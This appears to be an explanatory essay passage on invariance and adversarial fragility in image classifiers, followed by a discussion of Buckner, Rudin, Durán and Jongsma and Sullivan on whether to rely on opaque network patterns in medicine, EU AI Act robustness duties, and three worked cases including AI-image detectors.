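Every classifier has to ignore most of the ways a picture could change. A CIFAR-10 network converts 3,072 pixel values into ten scores, so around any image there are at least 3,062 independent directions in which a very small change has almost no effect on the scores. This insensitivity is useful when the changes are irrelevant, such as a different background, but it is a fault when they include changes to the object that the label describes.

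Networks that connect pictures with language can respond surprisingly little to what is in a picture. Salvatore and colleagues report that CLIP typically gives a photograph a similarity score of about 0.3 with a simple matching caption, such as "an image of a cat", and gives random static about 0.25 with the same kind of caption. Replacing the photograph with static thus lowers the score by only about a sixth. With long, detailed captions, the score for static falls to about 0.17. This comparison makes CLIP look worse than it is in normal use. There, it picks the best match for a picture from several captions, so the differences between scores matter more than their size.

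Adversarial training could worsen a network's tendency to keep its answer when the correct label has changed. It teaches the network to give the same answer after any change up to a set size, on the assumption that no such change affects the correct label. Bartoldson and colleagues found early signs that the perturbations used in training, like those used in testing, sometimes change what a picture shows. If a picture of a horse no longer looks like one to people after such a change, the network still learns to label it a horse.

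The standard test rewards the same mistake, because a network can reach 100 percent robust accuracy only by giving the original label even to the 727 images that no longer fit it. To test for excessive invariance, researchers instead have to change a picture until people give it a new label, and then check whether the network changes its answer too.

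## Whether to rely on a pattern nobody can read

Measurements of accuracy and robustness do not settle whether a doctor should act on a network's answer when nobody can read the pattern behind it. Some philosophers and computer scientists think a good enough track record justifies relying on such a network. Others want to know where the pattern comes from, or want a different kind of model.

### Buckner's argument

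Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, argues that scientists should neither throw unreadable patterns away nor trust them just because they predict well. His argument has four premises:

1. Networks find patterns that predict the labels of new data but that people cannot recognise.
2. Such a pattern may be inherent in the data, or it may be an artefact, which is a systematic pattern produced when an instrument or method interacts with the world.
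3. An artefact can be good evidence once people know where it comes from, but until then they can easily misread it.
4. Nobody yet knows which of the networks' patterns are artefacts.

If these premises are right, discarding the patterns wastes information and using them naively risks serious mistakes. Buckner concludes that researchers need a theory of the artefacts that deep networks produce.

Buckner's evidence for the first premise is mainly Ilyas and colleagues' experiment with apparently wrong labels. Many researchers had assumed that networks were responding to random noise, but noise would not have helped a network label new photographs, as these patterns did. Some people therefore treated the patterns as real properties of the objects. Buckner points out that an artefact can also predict reliably, because it appears every time the same conditions occur.

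The Doppler effect is his simplest example. Suppose a train's horn sounds at 400 hertz, the train travels at 30 metres per second and sound travels at 340. A person beside the track hears about 439 hertz as the train approaches and 368 as it leaves. Someone who doesn't know the cause will think the horn changed its note. Someone who does can use the two notes to work out the train's speed:

340 × (439 − 368) / (439 + 368) ≈ 30 metres per second

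Buckner's other main example, the Gibbs phenomenon, comes from the Fourier methods that researchers use to separate coarse from fine detail. Take a signal that jumps back and forth between −1 and 1. Engineers can approximate it by adding smooth waves:

(4/π) · (sin x + ⅓ sin 3x + ⅕ sin 5x + …)

With five waves, the sum overshoots just after each upward jump and reaches about 1.18 instead of 1. With 125 waves, it still reaches about 1.18, but the peak is 25 times closer to the jump. No finite number of waves removes the overshoot. The overshoot is therefore good evidence of where the signal jumps, but a poor guide to its height.

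People produce artefacts too. When Buckner lived in Germany, sunlight flickering through the trees of one forest on his cycling route reliably gave him a visual migraine, in which a jagged arc spreads across the field of view. He had these migraines nowhere else in Germany, so the arc was a perfect sign that he was in that forest on a sunny day, even though it was not a property of the forest.

However, a pattern can be real even if people can't see it. Many animals, including many birds, have four kinds of colour receptor, while most people have three. A patch of feathers that looks dull to a person may look striking to a bird, and anyone studying how the bird chooses a mate would need to know that.

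### Green, grue and the scanner

Buckner connects these patterns to a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Call something "grue" if it is green before 2030 or blue from then on. Every emerald anyone has examined so far has been green, and therefore also grue. These observations fit both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", but the two hypotheses predict different colours for 2030. Goodman asked what justifies choosing "green".

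Whether a definition mentions a date depends on which words we start with, so the date in the definition of "grue" doesn't by itself make it a bad category. Suppose "grue" means green before 2030 and blue afterwards, and "bleen" means blue before 2030 and green afterwards. A person who grew up with those words would have to define "green" as grue before 2030 and bleen afterwards, so to that person "green" would be the category with a date in it. Goodman concluded that we favour "green" only because we have always used it.

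The philosopher W. V. Quine replied that the preference is not arbitrary. Evolution shaped our senses to notice features such as green because noticing them helped our ancestors survive, which gives us some reason to trust the categories that seem natural to us. But Quine also expected mature sciences to gradually replace this inherited sense of similarity with whatever features gave the best-confirmed results. Buckner builds on this second point, arguing that if patterns people find unnatural allow better predictions, Quine's reasoning supports using them.

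The case for relying on a pattern nobody can read is stronger for subjects our ancestors never had to deal with. In its first competition to predict how proteins fold, the AlphaFold network beat the best analytical models on 40 of 43 test proteins. Buckner speculates that it may have used patterns spread along the whole protein chain, much like the scattered patterns in photographs.

Goodman's puzzle also has a practical version in hospitals. Until a hospital replaces its scanner, "this texture means cancer" and "this texture means cancer on the present scanner" both fit every image it has. In-distribution accuracy cannot separate the two hypotheses, however many images researchers test. But medical researchers can get images from another hospital, whereas nobody today can examine an emerald from 2030.

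### Testing the premises

Buckner treats "non-robust" and "unreadable to people" as the same thing, which complicates his first premise. People may be able to see a non-robust pattern but miss it only because nobody has taught them to look for it.

Dividing patterns into inherent ones and artefacts also leaves out a common case, in which a pattern is real but still the wrong thing to rely on. For example, some networks used chest drains as a sign of a collapsed lung, and the drains were real objects, not products of a scanner or a network.

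Whether people call something an artefact can also depend on their purpose, so it is clearer to define artefacts by how they arise and to decide separately whether a particular one is useful. Buckner imagines engineers applying the Fourier method to a recording of a heartbeat. If they want to know the heart rate, the Gibbs overshoot may help by marking the sudden changes. If they want to measure voltage to set a pacemaker, treating the overshoot as part of the signal could cause a serious mistake. The overshoot has the same origin in both cases.

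Buckner first suggests looking for artefacts by sorting non-robust features into types. He would keep Goh's "ensembles" of weak cues and discard "containments", because a containment only adds a useless fragile feature to a good robust one. He describes ensembles as robust, but the average of 3,072 weak cues is easy to reverse, so a useful type of feature may still be unsafe to rely on.

He also suggests training many different networks on the same data. If they all find the same pattern, it is less likely to be an artefact of one design. Early image generators, for example, produced a visible checkerboard pattern, which researchers traced to the step size in one operation and reduced by enlarging the image differently.

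This test is weaker when the networks share their data. Suppose a researcher thinks a pattern has a 50 percent chance of being a real sign of disease, a 30 percent chance of being a trace of how the hospital made the images, and a 20 percent chance of being an artefact of one network's design. Networks with other designs would always find a real sign or a hospital trace, but each would find a design artefact only one time in ten. If three other networks all find the pattern, a design artefact becomes very unlikely, but the chance of a real sign rises only to 62.5 percent. More networks could not raise it further, because they would all find the hospital's trace too.

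Testing the pattern on new equipment provides much better evidence. If a real sign would survive a change of scanner 90 percent of the time, and a trace left by the hospital would survive only 20 percent of the time, a pattern that survives now has an 88 percent chance of being real.

Recent work on networks' uncertainty supports this caution. *Trust Me, I Know the Way* (2025) links reliance on shortcuts to disagreement between different rules that fit the same training data, so disagreement can be a useful warning. But it notes that the rules will not disagree if they all use the same shortcut.

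Buckner's test can also reject a real pattern, because networks trained without labels often miss patterns that networks trained with labels use.

In the longer version of his argument, Buckner proposes intervention as a better test. Taking medicine for the migraine would remove the jagged arc but leave the forest unchanged, so the arc is not part of the forest. If changing a pattern in a protein chain changed how the protein folded, that would be strong evidence that the pattern was more than an artefact. He doubts that every science should require this test, because some useful patterns may be impossible to manipulate.

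Researchers studying medical images have to change real conditions as well as edit the images. For example, scanning the same patient before and after treatment can show whether a pattern changes with the disease.

### The case for relying on a good record

Doctors often rely on treatments they cannot explain. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for decades without being sure why it helps. They have also made mistakes when they had a plausible explanation. Surgeons treating breast cancer long preferred to remove as much tissue as possible because a theory of the disease implied that this would prevent its return, until clinical trials showed the theory was false.

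If an unreadable network detects more disease than the alternatives, refusing to use it will harm some patients. Regulators approve a drug for particular conditions, and they could limit the risk of using a network in the same way, by approving it only for the task and the kinds of patients researchers have tested it on.

The comparison with aspirin is imperfect because a network's cue depends on the machine that made the image, while aspirin is the same molecule in every hospital. A drug trial tests what patients will actually receive, but a trial of a network tests it with particular scanners, staining methods and file formats, any of which may change the following year.

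Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, give the argument for reliability a more exact form, which they call computational reliabilism. Doctors are justified in believing an algorithm's result if a reliable process produced it, meaning one that gives trustworthy results most of the time. They take four kinds of evidence from earlier work on computer simulations:

- verification and validation, which compare the program's results with known solutions and with experiments
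- robustness analysis, which asks whether a result is an artefact of the model or reflects its core features
- a history of successful and unsuccessful uses
- the judgement of experts

Robustness analysis involves much the same question that Buckner raises, so this approach does not escape the problem of artefacts. Expert judgement, which Durán and Jongsma consider especially important in medicine, is also least helpful here. An expert can check whether a result makes sense for a patient, but not whether an invisible texture is really in the tissue.

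A good test record is also limited evidence of reliability. A network that makes no mistakes on 300 test patients could still have a true error rate of about 1 percent, because a network with that rate would make no mistakes on 300 patients about 5 percent of the time. Even that upper limit holds only for patients and images like those in the test. Durán and Jongsma acknowledge that reliability depends on where a program is used, and mention that a cancer program's reliability differed between a New York hospital and Copenhagen.

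They also separate believing a result from acting on it. Suppose an algorithm reliably detects that a premature baby is at high risk of a dangerous infection. Some doctors would give antibiotics immediately, while others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both groups trust the result and put safety first, but they weigh the risks differently. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) begin their reply, *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, with this distinction between justified belief and justified action. They find parts of the argument compelling but still see reasons for fear.

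A network's accuracy may not benefit patients if doctors misinterpret its answers or patients do not accept them. A slightly less accurate program that doctors understand could produce better results. Only a trial that tracks patients' health, not just the network's answers, can show which program helps patients more.

### The case for readable models

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that people should use models they can understand in the first place. She calls a model interpretable if its form is restricted so that people can follow it or so that it fits what they know about the subject. For example, it might use a short list of rules, or be unable to lower its estimate of a patient's risk when a known danger sign gets worse.

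She objects to using a second model to explain an unreadable one. If the two models agree 90 percent of the time, the explanation is wrong in one case in ten, and users can't tell which. Even if the models always agree, the explanation may give the wrong reasons. Suppose a program predicts future arrests from age and criminal record, both of which are correlated with race. A second model could reproduce those predictions using race, even though the program never used it. Similarly, Glocker and colleagues showed that recovering race from a network trained on X-rays does not prove that the network relies on it.

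Another weakness of saliency maps is that they show which parts of an image a network used but not how it used them. In Rudin's example, the maps for a photograph of a dog look essentially the same whether they explain the label "Siberian husky" or "transverse flute".

Durán and Jongsma also distrust explanations from a second program, because that program may be just as opaque as the one it explains. This argument does not apply to Rudin's proposal, since an interpretable model needs no second program. Their other objection is that interpretable models might defeat the purpose of using AI at all. Whether they do depends on how much accuracy the models lose.

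Rudin calls it a myth that models people can read must be less accurate. COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again, was no more accurate than three simple rules based on age and the number of past crimes. In a project to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, different methods differed in accuracy by at most 1 percent on a fixed set of data. Being able to read the results helped her team find errors in the data, and correcting these improved the predictions much more than changing methods did.

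These examples all use records with meaningful entries, such as a person's age or a cable's history, whereas a pixel means very little by itself. For images, she makes the weaker claim that designers can build some kinds of interpretability into classifiers without losing accuracy.

The model with 3,072 weak cues shows how much accuracy a readable classifier could lose in the worst case. Rudin cites the estimate that people can keep about seven items in mind at once, give or take two. Averaging nine of the weak cues, the top of that range, would give the right label 56 percent of the time, compared with 99.7 percent for all of them. If the evidence is spread that thinly, no short list of pixels can replace the network. But in many problems the evidence is more concentrated. For example, measurements that clinicians already know how to make can predict sex from the retina fairly well.

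Rudin also sees a role for unreadable models in research. They can show how much accuracy is possible, which gives people a reason to keep looking for better measurements. In the study where ophthalmologists learned to distinguish men's retinas from women's, researchers also used the network to get ideas for what to measure.

In one well-known case, a network trained to predict deaths from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as being at lower risk than other patients. The prediction was correct, because hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment saved many of them. But using it to decide who needed intensive care would have been dangerous. One could reasonably conclude that doctors need models they can read, or that they should use a model only for the exact purpose researchers have tested it for. The second approach depends on someone noticing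 that the purpose has changed, which is easier with a readable model.

Ilyas and colleagues want instead to change the training so that it includes human assumptions about what matters in a picture. Adversarial training does this in a limited way, but it makes networks somewhat less accurate on ordinary images.

Mouton and colleagues, who measured this trade-off on medical images, think fragile patterns probably make a network less trustworthy, because doctors would find its answers harder to justify. But they say it is unclear whether doctors would prefer a more accurate network or one that is steadier and easier to interpret, and they suggest asking doctors about particular uses.

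### Evidence that connects a model to the world

Sullivan (2019), in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, argues that the main obstacle to learning about the world through a network is a lack of scientific evidence connecting the network to what it is supposed to describe, rather than the network's complexity. She calls this lack of evidence "link uncertainty".

*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) recounts her example, Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. Simulated residents move when too few of their neighbours resemble them, and separate districts can form even if nobody wants complete separation. Everyone can understand the model, but it shows only how segregation could happen. It explains segregation in a real city only if there is evidence that people there behave this way.

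The same reasoning applies to an unreadable network. Delavari and colleagues reduced link uncertainty by measuring blood vessels in new photographs and confirming that some features differ between men and women. Some uncertainty remains because nobody has shown that the most accurate networks use those features. A complete link requires evidence both that the pattern accompanies the label in the world and that the network responds to the pattern.

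Good evidence that a pattern is linked to a disease may justify a doctor in using a network that detects it, but whether the doctor then understands the pattern depends on what counts as understanding. The evidence does not necessarily show why the disease produces the pattern, and without that explanation the doctor can't predict which treatments or other illnesses might remove it.

Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, examines Sullivan's comparison with simple scientific models and considers machine-learning models as phenomenological ones, which describe regularities in observations but not their causes. For example, people can rely on a tide table based only on past measurements without any theory of the moon, but the table may fail after someone dredges the harbour. A classifier trained on one hospital's images may also fail when conditions change.

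In *Inductive risk, understanding, and opaque machine learning models*, Sullivan also argues that when being wrong carries greater risk, a model needs stronger outside testing and more transparency about how it works. This position is closer to Rudin's than her earlier argument might suggest.

The two sides agree on more than their titles imply, because both want extensive testing. They disagree about how to deal with conditions nobody has tested. No hospital can try every scanner, patient group and file format in advance. A hospital that knows where a pattern comes from can better predict which changes are likely to matter, so it has a practical reason to look for an explanation even when the network already has a good record.

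### What EU law requires

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate and robust, and to resist attacks. High-risk systems include many of those used in healthcare, law enforcement, education and employment. The Act is in force, but these duties do not apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), a recent amendment moved their start date to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others.

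The word "appropriate" leaves a lot undecided. Improving a network's performance on damaged images may worsen its performance on ordinary ones. Bastounis and colleagues argue that general rules without figures must take account of mathematical results suggesting that some weaknesses are unavoidable. Those results depend on assumptions that real images may not satisfy, so they are a reason to specify the tests rather than abandon the requirement.

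### Four questions for three uses

Whether to rely on a cue that people cannot read depends on four things. If people know where the cue comes from, they can better predict when it will fail. If it still works after the equipment changes, it is less likely to come from that equipment. If someone can gain by faking it, past accuracy is a poor guide, because that person will look for cases in which the network fails. And if people can check the answers later, they can stop using the network before it does much harm.

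| Question | Sex from retinal photographs | Race signals in disease detectors | Traces of image generators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does anyone know where the cue comes from? | Partly | Partly | Often |
| Does it survive a change of equipment? | Mostly | Mostly | Often not |
| Does anyone gain by faking it? | Hardly anyone | Hardly anyone | Yes |
| Can people check errors later? | Easily | With difficulty | Rarely |

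Predicting sex from the retina is the easiest case. Researchers know some of the visible differences, and one network kept most of its accuracy on photographs from another source. Patients have little reason to fake the cue, and mistakes are quickly found by checking their records. But doctors already know their patients' sex, so the prediction is useful mainly for research. Researchers can reasonably rely on it to find new differences between men's and women's eyes, as long as someone then measures those differences directly.

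Networks that recognise race in X-rays can still do so in images from other hospitals. This would be encouraging if doctors wanted to detect race, but in a network for detecting disease, it means the network could consistently treat patients differently by race. Part of the signal seems to come from how staff take the X-rays, and nobody knows how much comes from patients' bodies or their illnesses.

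Diagnostic errors are also hard to notice. Patients can say whether the network identified their race correctly, but a disease it missed may not come to light for years. Comparing the network's diagnoses with the original doctors' won't reveal a disease that both missed. A hospital should therefore use later test results or patients' later health to check how often the network misses disease in each racial group. Existing evidence does not show that disease detectors generally use race, but a particular one still might.

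The cue in AI-generated images is in practice the worst of the three to rely on. By Buckner's standard it should be the best, because researchers often know exactly where it comes from, such as the way a generator enlarges a small grid of numbers. But a new generator may not leave the trace, and saving a picture in another format may weaken it. People who want to pass off generated pictures as photographs have good reason to remove it, and someone who wants to discredit a real photograph could try to add it.

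Mistakes are also a serious problem when generated pictures are rare. Suppose 100 of every 10,000 pictures on a website are generated, and a detector correctly identifies 95 percent of each kind. It will catch 95 of the generated pictures but also flag 495 real photographs, so about 84 percent of the pictures it flags will be real. Their owners may have no way to prove the pictures are real, and the website may never find out which of its decisions were wrong.

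A detector can still help by flagging pictures for a person to check against other evidence, such as the original file or other photographs of the same event. Its output alone should not be the basis for calling a photograph fake. Knowing where a cue comes from does not make it safe to rely on when someone else can change it.
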